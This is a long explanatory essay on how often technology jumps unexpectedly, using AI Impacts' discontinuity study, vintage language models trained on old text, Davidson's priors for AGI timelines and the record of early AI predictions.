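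## How often technology has advanced by surprise

Studies of old forecasts miss any technology that no one forecast. Researchers have looked for surprises in two other ways. One group looked for jumps in measured trends, such as the speed of travel, and others have tried to identify events that earlier writing gave no reason to expect. The atomic bomb was a surprise by the first measure but much less of one by the second. It advanced explosives by thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. But according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists mostly came to think such a weapon plausible from about 1939, so they had about six years' warning.

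### Turning a jump into years

The largest count of sudden jumps in technology is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which kept expanding it until 2020. The group wanted to know whether AI might improve abruptly, so it looked at how often other technologies had done so. It calls a jump a discontinuity and measures it by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

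The researchers started from about ninety suggestions. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that these came from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts, image searches for graphs with abrupt rises, and a reward for good examples, which Discover reported as $50 to $500. For each suggestion, they looked for a measure the invention should have improved and for past data on that measure. A new cotton gin, for instance, might raise the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They avoided measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and set many suggestions aside for lack of data.

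Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the machine is 95 years early. When a trend looked exponential, the researchers did the same calculation with growth rates. They counted a jump of ten years or more as substantial and one of a hundred or more as large. Many old records are so patchy that any new data point is likely to fall off the trend line, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break with a well-established trend.

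| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Clear jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Separate events behind them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes the ten events in the last column: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a new superconductor. Grace expects that the data still contain many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

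### The bomb and penicillin

The atomic bomb made one of the largest jumps in the study. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT are needed to match one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, in about the year 800, rated roughly 0.5, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 rated about 1.8. That 3.6-fold improvement took 1,142 years, or about 620 years per doubling. The plutonium bomb of 1945 rated about 4,500, which is 2,500 times the chemical record, or a little over eleven doublings. At the earlier rate, those doublings would have taken about 7,000 years.

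The 7,000-year figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. If explosives had been improving along a straight line, gaining 1.3 points in 1,142 years, the same jump would equal about four million years of progress. The bomb was far off the trend by either figure, but the specific number 7,000 deserves little weight.

Whether a technology made a sudden jump also depends on what one measures. In 2014 dollars, each ton of TNT-equivalent from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to produce, or $111,000 with development included. A ton of actual TNT cost a little over $10,000. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign that nuclear weapons were a cheaper source of explosive power in 1946. The jump was in explosive power per unit of weight, which mattered a great deal because aeroplanes had to carry the bombs.

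People still argue about what caused the jump. AI Impacts attributes it more to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy than to the chain reaction. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects to explaining the suddenness by physics alone, because people also had to expand production of uranium and plutonium. Another replies that people can make almost any pattern appear in the history of technology by choosing the measure and the period. Both points are fair, and the second applies to every figure in the table.

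Penicillin is at least as famous as the bomb, but it made no such jump. AI Impacts looked at American deaths from syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses, and found no jump of even ten years' worth of progress between 1916 and 2015. Deaths fell quickly around the time penicillin arrived, but the steepest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. They already had an effective drug, though patients found it terrible to take, and shortly before that they had been using mercury and deliberate infection with malaria. By Grace's account, penicillin was much easier to take than the earlier drug but not much better at curing the people who took it.

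Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is also a disappointing example. It was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are poor, and American cotton production seems to have been growing just as fast before it. The printing press mainly changed the rate of growth in European book production, cutting the doubling time from 104 years to 43. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

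### Looking where jumps were likely

AI Impacts paid people for examples of abrupt progress, which is a poor way to learn how common such progress is. Collections of expert blunders have the same problem. AI Impacts acknowledges this, describing its cases as heavily skewed towards jumps and its rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Unlike most collectors of blunders, it also published the cases that didn't fit. These are the more informative half of the results, because 18 of the 38 trends contained no jump of ten years even though somebody had thought progress looked abrupt in most of the areas studied.

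The researchers may, however, have missed some jumps, because they studied several trends only over short periods. Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had first supposed, partly because the team kept finding them where it wasn't looking. On average, a trend had about one clear, large jump per thousand years of record, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress measured.

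The number of surprises depends as much on the choice of measures as on the choice of inventions. Four of the ten events are records for getting something across the Atlantic, so a list with fewer Atlantic measures would be shorter. The researchers also found more jumps in trends for single features of products, such as size (4.6 per trend), than in other trends (0.7). A single feature can jump because one person decides to pay for it. The *Great Eastern* of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, though only 11 to 13 years ahead of the faster-than-exponential trend that ship sizes had actually been following. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away sent its shells about 25 miles up, when the earlier record was around one mile. Grace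 suspects that engineers could have built something like it well before, if anyone had wanted a gun so inaccurate that it could barely hit a city. Neither case is strong evidence of what experts had thought possible.

Counting in years also makes progress look more sudden in slow fields and steadier in fast ones. In a technology that doubles every 620 years, a hundred-year jump is an improvement of about 12 per cent. In one that doubles every year, it is a factor of about 10³⁰, which no invention is likely to achieve. This is a reason not to be too reassured that neither of the study's two AI trends had a ten-year jump. One trend was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, where the most striking point was four years ahead. The other was the error rate in an image-labelling contest, which a program called AlexNet won in 2012. The researchers had only two earlier years to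 compare AlexNet's result with.

### Jumps that people saw coming

Most large jumps in the twentieth century came with some warning, while one of the discoveries that most astonished physicists barely left the trend.

| Event | Measure | Jump | What people had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 years | A newspaper prize and several competing crews |
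| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 years | Physicists thought them plausible from about 1939 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 years | Rockets were improving faster than aircraft |
| First copper-oxide superconductor, 1986 | Highest superconducting temperature | 26 years | Accepted theory seemed to rule out going much higher |
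| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years | The discovery of the year before |

The 1919 flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wrights' first aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it could have stayed up for the whole crossing. Aircraft got steadily faster over the next sixteen years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic speed record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so, they were about four times as fast as the best liner.

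The missile crossed a similar threshold. A projectile that coasts most of the way across an ocean must travel extremely fast to reach the other side, so the first one to succeed was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this.

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists took the theory of 1957 to rule them out above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found one at around that temperature in a ceramic, a kind of material nobody expected to work, and won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. That result was only 26 years ahead of the trend. The big jump, to over 90 kelvin, came a year later, when physicists already knew where to look. Counting jumps therefore emphasizes 1987, although the 1986 result showed that the experts' theory was missing something.

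### Measuring surprise with a model from 1930

The ideal way to find out what earlier writing gave people reason to expect would be to question a reader who had read everything up to a certain date and nothing after it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern language model to pretend to be such a reader does not work well, because the instruction does not reliably remove what the model learned from later texts. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone, which are called vintage language models.

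The best known is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases.

"Surprise" has an exact meaning here. A language model goes through a text token by token and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually follows a probability of *p*, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10. The researchers add up the scores and divide by the length of the text, so that long sentences don't score higher just for being long:

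surprise in bits per byte = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) / number of bytes

A byte is about one letter of English. Levine and colleagues computed the surprise of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *A Language Model from 1913*. They built a model with 7.24 billion parameters from 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, then scored it, talkie and several smaller vintage models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries. The untuned version of talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. Over a description sixty letters long, the difference adds up to 28 bits, so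 talkie gave the later description a probability about 270 million times lower. A modern model's scores stayed fairly flat over the same decades, so the later descriptions were not simply harder to predict.

More of these models appear every few months. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models built from text before 1918, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Comparing models within such a family could in principle show whether an event became less surprising as its date approached. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model on texts from 1800 to 1875, and its output described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

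### Later facts in old text

It is hard to keep later facts out of a model trained on old text. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could produce details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some leaks come from modern introductions and footnotes to old books. Luo and colleagues traced others to library catalogues that date every issue of a periodical by its first. Their 1913 model contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, apparently from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and they traced this to a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789.

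Leaks make later events look less surprising, so they can't explain the rise in surprise after the cutoff and may have hidden part of it. They also seem to be rare. When Luo and colleagues asked about events after each model's cutoff, no model gave correct details for more than 0.9 per cent of them. But a model could have been trained on text about a later event and still fail this test, because the models are poor at recalling even events from before their cutoffs. The conversational version of talkie gave some correct detail for 53 per cent of those earlier events and got both the details and the year right for 35 per cent. For the 1913 model, the figures were at most about 20 and 6 per cent.

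### Surprising words and surprising inventions

A more serious problem is that the score measures the text, not the event. "Astronauts dock with the station" would probably score high in 1930 on vocabulary alone, whereas "A man walks on the Moon" describes something more astonishing in words that were already common in Victorian times. Luo and colleagues also included the year in the text they scored, and a model trained on almost no text from after 1913 will score "1965" as surprising whatever happened that year. Most of the events are wars, elections and other news rather than inventions, so we could learn little about technology even from a perfect score for them.

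The best evidence on this comes from China. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840, then tested how well it predicted official annals of the Qing dynasty that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals describe events before and after 1840 in much the same style. The model's surprise, measured relative to a modern model's, was 38 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820, but it rose gradually, starting before 1840. Part of the difference may come from shared sources, because the annals draw on the same court records that supply most of the model's text on the dynasty, and those records stop in 1820.

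Liu then trained smaller models on different selections of text. Adding the later court records and some later books made the training text only 2.7 per cent longer but cut the excess surprise about in half. The two models' scores diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin. A third model, trained on nothing from the Qing dynasty, gave the events after 1840 surprise scores another 17 per cent higher than the 1840 model's. Neither model had been trained on text about those years, but the third was worse at predicting the way Qing officials wrote.

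The rise in talkie's scores after 1930 shows that its training text mostly stops there, which its developers already knew. It does not show that the 1960s were harder to foresee than the 1990s. The levelling off may mean only that the wording had become about as unfamiliar to the model as it was going to get. Levine and colleagues and Luo and colleagues scored only things that happened. A fairer test would pair real inventions with plausible ones that never arrived, describe both in equally plain words, and check whether the model could tell them apart.

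Levine and colleagues want to test more directly whether a vintage model can arrive at later inventions by itself. Their examples of such inventions include a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. So far they have tried computer programming. After seeing a few examples in Python, a modern programming language, models trained on pre-1931 text could write one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

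### Why talkie is not an expert of 1930

Asking talkie directly what will be possible is a poor substitute for the scores, because its answers can be wrong even about what had been done before its cutoff. In a transcript a user published as *Will man ever fly around a moon?*, it answered that a man trying to circle the Moon would "fall dead from exhaustion" long before he had finished. It also called it "highly improbable that man will ever be able to fly across the Atlantic", and said the nearest approach was Louis Blériot's flight from Calais to Dover, which it dated to 1910, a year late. Alcock and Brown had flown across the Atlantic in 1919, more than eleven years before talkie's cutoff.

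This is an opinion from about 1910, though it looks like a good addition to the lists of wrong denials. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) stresses that the model's training text ends in 1930 but also includes much older writing. The training doesn't teach the model to prefer the newest source. Landymore, in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, quotes Duvenaud as saying that the model can't work out its own cutoff date. In tests of how well models match the style of a given date, *Chronologic* (2026) reports an error of 12.6 years for the conversational version of talkie and 6.6 years for Kimi K3, a modern model trained on later writing about the whole period.

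Its other forecasts are no more reliable. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted steamships would link London and New York in ten days in 2026, though the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. In response to one questioner, it rated a second world war unlikely, but in response to another, according to Landymore, it predicted that one would break out in 1936. It also forecast that the sun would stop shining by 1999. The developers used a present-day AI model to grade its answers while they tuned it for conversation, so its conversational style is not purely that of its period.

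An engineer in 1930 might well have doubted that passengers would ever cross the Atlantic by air in large numbers, but he would have known the flight was possible, because Charles Lindbergh had become world famous for making it alone in 1927.

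## How often a sought technology arrives, and what that implies for AGI

In 1956, a small group of researchers met at Dartmouth College to work on machines that think, and most accounts date the field of AI from that meeting. Seventy years later, by most people's standards, nobody has built AGI. Someone who knew only this, and roughly how long other ambitious projects have taken, could still estimate the chance that AGI will arrive in the next ten years. Statisticians call such an estimate a prior. It gives the starting odds, which Bayes' rule then updates with specific evidence such as what AI systems can already do.

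### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest way to get a prior from a run of failures goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day and that, before the first day, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The answer is then (*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2), which is the share of sunrises in the record after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure. After three real sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

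After 70 years without AGI, the chance that it doesn't arrive next year either is 71/72, and the chance that it doesn't arrive in the next ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81. The chance that it arrives within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12 per cent.

Laplace's rule gives implausibly high probabilities when applied from 1956. With no failures yet, it puts the chance of AGI at 50 per cent in the first year and 91 per cent within the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, rising to 99 per cent if each trial lasts a month and falling to 83 per cent if each lasts two years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, notes that the same reasoning would lead someone looking at a month-old building to expect it to stand for about another month. The rule ignores the fact that most buildings last much longer than that and most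 ambitious research takes much longer than a year.

### Davidson's formula

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson kept the assumption that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, but let the user choose the start date, what counts as one trial, and *f*, the chance that the first trial succeeds. The user also chooses how many imaginary successes to add, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson prefers a number between 0.5 and 1. Laplace used 1, which keeps the formula short.

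One imaginary success then goes with 1/*f* − 1 imaginary failures. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next trial fails is (1/*f* − 1 + *n*) / (1/*f* + *n*). When we multiply these fractions for *m* trials in a row, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so:

chance of success within *m* more trials = *m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

If each year since 1956 is a trial, *n* is now 70, and *m* is 10 for the next ten years.

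| *f* | Years needed for an even chance, as seen in 1956 | Chance within ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance within ten years, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The seventy years of failure matter a lot to someone who expected quick success but hardly at all to someone who expected to wait three centuries. The decades of failed attempts that doubters often cite are a good argument against near-certainty that AGI is close, but they can't justify a very low estimate by themselves. A low estimate has to come mainly from a low *f*, meaning a belief that the problem looked extremely hard before anyone started. However large *f* is, the last column can't exceed 10/80, or 12.5 per cent.

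Using half an imaginary success instead of one gives failures more weight and lowers the 2026 figures to about 4 per cent at *f* = 1/100 and 2.2 per cent at *f* = 1/300. The choice of *f* affects the figures more than this change does.

### Where *f* comes from

Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The definition used here has no cost limit. Davidson drew *f* from four reference classes.

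He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. He estimated *f* at 1/50 on an optimistic reading and 1/300 on a cautious one. The cautious estimate implies a 25 per cent chance of success in the first hundred years. He thought anything below 1/3000 was too pessimistic for a field with this kind of record.

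Another class was technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed that there have been two so far, and that the chance of another in any period is proportional to the technological progress made in it. AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than a transformative technology of any kind, so this gave an upper limit of 1/130 on AGI's annual probability.

He also checked whether his method would predict too many new technologies. By his count, researchers in 2020 were pursuing about ten transformative technologies, and he put the expected number to arrive in a decade at less than 0.5. He concluded that *f* should be below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view.

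The last class was famous mathematical conjectures, which suggested about 1/170. Davidson considered this the best-measured class and the least relevant one.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Dividing or multiplying 1/300 by three would put today's ten-year chance between 1 and 5.6 per cent.

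In 2021 his central value gave a 4 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He then averaged over other ways of counting trials and allowed a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. This gave 8 per cent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and 20 per cent by 2100.

### When the trying began

The most obvious objection is that 1956 is an arbitrary date. Davidson considered several others, and the formula gives these chances of AGI in the next ten years:

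| Start | Reason for choosing it | *f* = 1/2 | *f* = 1/100 | *f* = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | A billion dollars could buy roughly the computing power of a brain | 27% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth meeting | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 11% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 1650 | Philosophers were trying to express reasoning in symbols | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.14% |

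When *f* is low, the choice among modern dates hardly matters. The ancient date makes a large difference only because the calculation gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a year with computers. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern ones. With *f* at 1/300, this weighting raises the bottom right figure from 0.14 per cent to between 1.7 and 1.9 per cent.

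This is a good reply for AGI, but the start date can matter more in other cases. Newcomb argued in 1901 that people had sought a flying machine for so long that they would probably go on failing. If we start counting 2,000 years before that, Laplace's rule gives flight a 0.5 per cent chance of arriving in the following decade, which fits his argument. If we start in 1799, when George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and separate propulsion, it gives 9 per cent. The second start looks much better now, partly because we know that Cayley's design was the right one. Nobody yet knows whether the work that began at Dartmouth will prove to be the right approach, as Cayley's did, or another failed one, like flapping wings.

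The mapmaker of 800 could not have used this method, because nobody was working on the map in question and so there were no trials to count.

### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so a year of research should count for more than it did then. Davidson therefore treated each 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as a trial. He used percentages because research tends to have diminishing returns, and because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take.

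To convert years into trials, he took 4.3 per cent as the normal growth rate of a research field, based on American research between 1930 and 2014, and 11 per cent as the rate for AI, based on published papers. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a normal year. The 70 years since 1956 then count as about 174 trials, and the next ten as about 25. With *f* at 1/300, the ten-year chance rises from 2.6 per cent to 25 / (299 + 174 + 25), or 5 per cent.

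He also tried counting increases in the computation used to train the largest AI system. This had grown by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020, when training the language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and assumed that the largest training run would then cost between $100 million and $100 billion, which would add three to six more factors of ten. His central estimate on this measure was a 15 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, partly because he gave half the weight to a late start date. Spending had passed the low end of his 2036 range by 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

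### Missing parts and impossible goals

Davidson's formula makes AGI more likely in the first year of work than in any later one, which is absurd. To correct this, he tried splitting AGI into several parts, each with its own unknown difficulty. If the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stays at 25 per cent, the split moves probability from the early decades to later ones. This raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two parts and 6.9 per cent with a hundred.

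It goes up because this version leaves out how many parts are still missing. Suppose we know that three parts are missing, that researchers have failed at each since 1956, and that each has the 20 per cent chance of being found by 2036 that Laplace's rule gave in 2020. If the three are independent, the chance of finding them all by then is only 0.8 per cent. They may not be independent, since a discovery that gives AI systems better memory might also help them to plan.

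The formula also implies that AGI will certainly arrive if people keep trying long enough. Someone who doubts this can set aside some probability that AGI is impossible and raise it as attempts fail. With 20 per cent set aside in 1956 and *f* at 1/300, the probability that AGI is impossible is now about 24 per cent, and the chance of AGI within ten years is 2 per cent instead of 2.6. With Laplace's *f* of 1/2, the probability that it is impossible rises to 95 per cent, because if AGI were that easy, somebody would probably have built it long ago. Davidson took results like this as a strong reason to keep *f* below 1/20.

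### Forgotten goals

A list of 11 technologies that scientists built is biased in the same way as a list of expert blunders, because people forget the ambitious goals that nobody reached. Davidson acknowledged this and tried to allow for it in his cautious estimate of 1/300.

A hypothetical example shows how large the correction might be. If half of all ambitious goals were reached within 75 years, *f* would be about 1/76, and AGI would now have a 6.5 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. If the list omitted one goal that was never reached for every success it included, only a quarter of all goals would have been reached within 75 years, *f* would be about 1/226, and the chance would be 3.3 per cent. With three omitted failures for every success, it would be 1.7 per cent. Forgotten failures could therefore cut the estimate to about a quarter, but they would have to be far more numerous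 than that to make AGI a negligible possibility.

AGI may also belong to none of these classes. Davidson's reviewers suggested others. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and cheap gold from lead. Another used the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. This is the reference class problem again, and averaging over several classes doesn't solve it. Davidson's main class does have one advantage over "technologies that experts called impossible", because it is defined by a well-funded effort to build the technology, which helps cause it to arrive, rather than by what experts said about it.

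### Famous conjectures, before and after 2026

The 1/170 figure for mathematics comes from *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's study for AI Impacts. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, with the dates when mathematicians proposed and settled them, and updated the list in 2020. The calculation also included conjectures that were still open, counting each as having lasted at least as long as it had so far, so this class includes failures, unlike the list of 11 technologies. The results fitted a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures open at any time would still be open 117 years later. This gives an open conjecture a chance of about 1 in 170 of being settled each year.

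The list still has biases. Bergal suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the half-life look too short, but that especially hard conjectures may also become famous, which would have the opposite effect.

Whatever the true rate was, it no longer holds. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). In July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939. Fortune (2026) reports that the result had been verified by the next morning.

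On 4 December OpenAI announced that another model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any four-dimensional space that can be stretched into the standard sphere can also be reshaped into it smoothly, without creases. OpenAI's papers describe infinitely many exceptions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, the company also supplied a disproof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but it covers only part of what is in the papers. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) groups the result with two others that AI achieved this year, on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow.

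These are famous successes, so they can't show by themselves how much the rate has changed. A list drawn up beforehand is a better test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, Poincaré's original conjecture about three dimensions. At the old rate of 1 in 170 a year, the other six should have produced about one solution every 28 years. Two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, were solved in 2026. The chance of two or more solutions in a given year at the old rate is about 1 in 1,900, and the institute had picked these problems partly because they were hard.

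In April the mathematician Terence Tao cautioned that AI's successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Those failures matter for estimating how often an AI system solves a problem it tries, but much less for estimating the half-life of conjectures, because one success settles a conjecture no matter how many attempts failed before it. By August, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), many mathematicians were calling the change a phase transition.

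The conjectures show that a rate measured when only people did the research can fail once machines join in, as they have in AI research. In Davidson's terms, trials may now be coming faster, which is a reason to raise *m* and not *f*, the chance of success on the first trial in 1956. Suppose the next ten years contain as much progress as fifty years at the old pace. Then *m* is 50, and the chance of AGI rises from 2.6 per cent to 12 per cent with *f* at 1/300, and from 5.6 per cent to 23 per cent with *f* at 1/100. Anyone who makes this adjustment has already used some of the specific evidence about AI and should not count it again.

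### Moving from the prior to a forecast

Such a prior is useful mainly for ruling out extreme confidence before anyone has looked at the specific evidence. Someone who gives AGI a 0.01 per cent chance in the next ten years, based only on the record since 1956, needs an *f* of about 1 in 100,000. In 1956, that would have meant giving AGI an even chance of arriving within about 100,000 years. The highest figure in the table of start dates is 27 per cent, so the history of past inventions doesn't justify being nearly certain that AGI is coming soon either.

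Specific evidence should then change the estimate, possibly by a lot. A probability of 2.6 per cent means odds of about 1 to 37. Suppose someone judges that AI systems as capable as today's are 20 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. The odds become 20 to 37, a probability of 35 per cent. Starting from 5.6 per cent, the same evidence gives 54 per cent. The factor of 20 is invented, but any serious forecast of AGI depends on some judgement of this kind, and that judgement can easily affect the result more than the choice between 1/100 and 1/300.

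In 2021 Davidson thought the evidence from current AI made AGI less likely in the next few years, because AI systems were not close to people at tasks such as writing a novel or doing scientific research. Ruling out AGI until the end of 2025 cut his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent. AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, so his 2021 settings also give 4.6 per cent for the years from 2026 to 2036. However, scientific research is no longer a good example of something AI systems can't do.

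Specific evidence can also lower an estimate below the prior. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, accept that AGI is possible but give it a 0.4 per cent chance of transforming the economy by 2043. They require AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work by robots, at human cost or less. They reach their estimate by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding wars and depressions. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces a low number. For example, ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each give 11 per cent.

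Their least likely step, at 16 per cent, is running an AGI equivalent to one person for less than $25 an hour. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, whereas Davidson used a colleague's median estimate of 10¹⁵. Their estimate would make a machine equal to a brain at least 100,000 times as expensive to run on the same hardware. Counting past inventions can't show which estimate is right.

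Most recent forecasts have moved towards earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest deciding in advance which observations should make planners revise their assumptions. People who planned for a long wait should do so if AI systems independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or automate more than half of AI research.

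## The record of predictions about AI

People have predicted when machines will think for as long as they have tried to build such machines. These predictions are the closest reference class for today's forecasts of AGI, because the goal is the same and many of the forecasters do the same kind of work.

A count of failed AGI predictions will make forecasters look too optimistic whatever their real bias, because until someone builds AGI, only predictions that were too early can fail. A prediction of AGI by 1980 failed in 1980, but nobody can yet show that a prediction of 2100 is too pessimistic. Predictions about narrower achievements, such as winning at chess, are more informative because they can turn out to be too early or too late.

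### The founders' promises

In 1955, four researchers wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth meeting. They claimed that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also claimed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves.

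*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that a careful reader of the time would have trusted this plan. Its four organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the designer of an early IBM computer, and they had divided the problem into sensible parts. Computers were already doing calculations that took people great skill, and nobody yet knew that understanding an English sentence would be much harder for them. One warning sign was that the IBM machine had about nine kilobytes of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a computer was assuming that most of what a brain does is unnecessary.

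In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues called the plan's predictions very wrong, and wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks it listed. Language models now use language well, and in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The founders misjudged the timing by decades, but their claim that the tasks were feasible looks much better than it did in 2014.

Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

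Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their original sources, doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to go on operating earth-moving equipment, serving customers face to face and solving some kinds of problem. This only partly supports Muehlhauser's reading, because Simon was applying the principle of comparative advantage, by which people keep the jobs where machines outdo them least, even if machines could do every job. His forecast about employment was moderate, but he still predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, and they could not.

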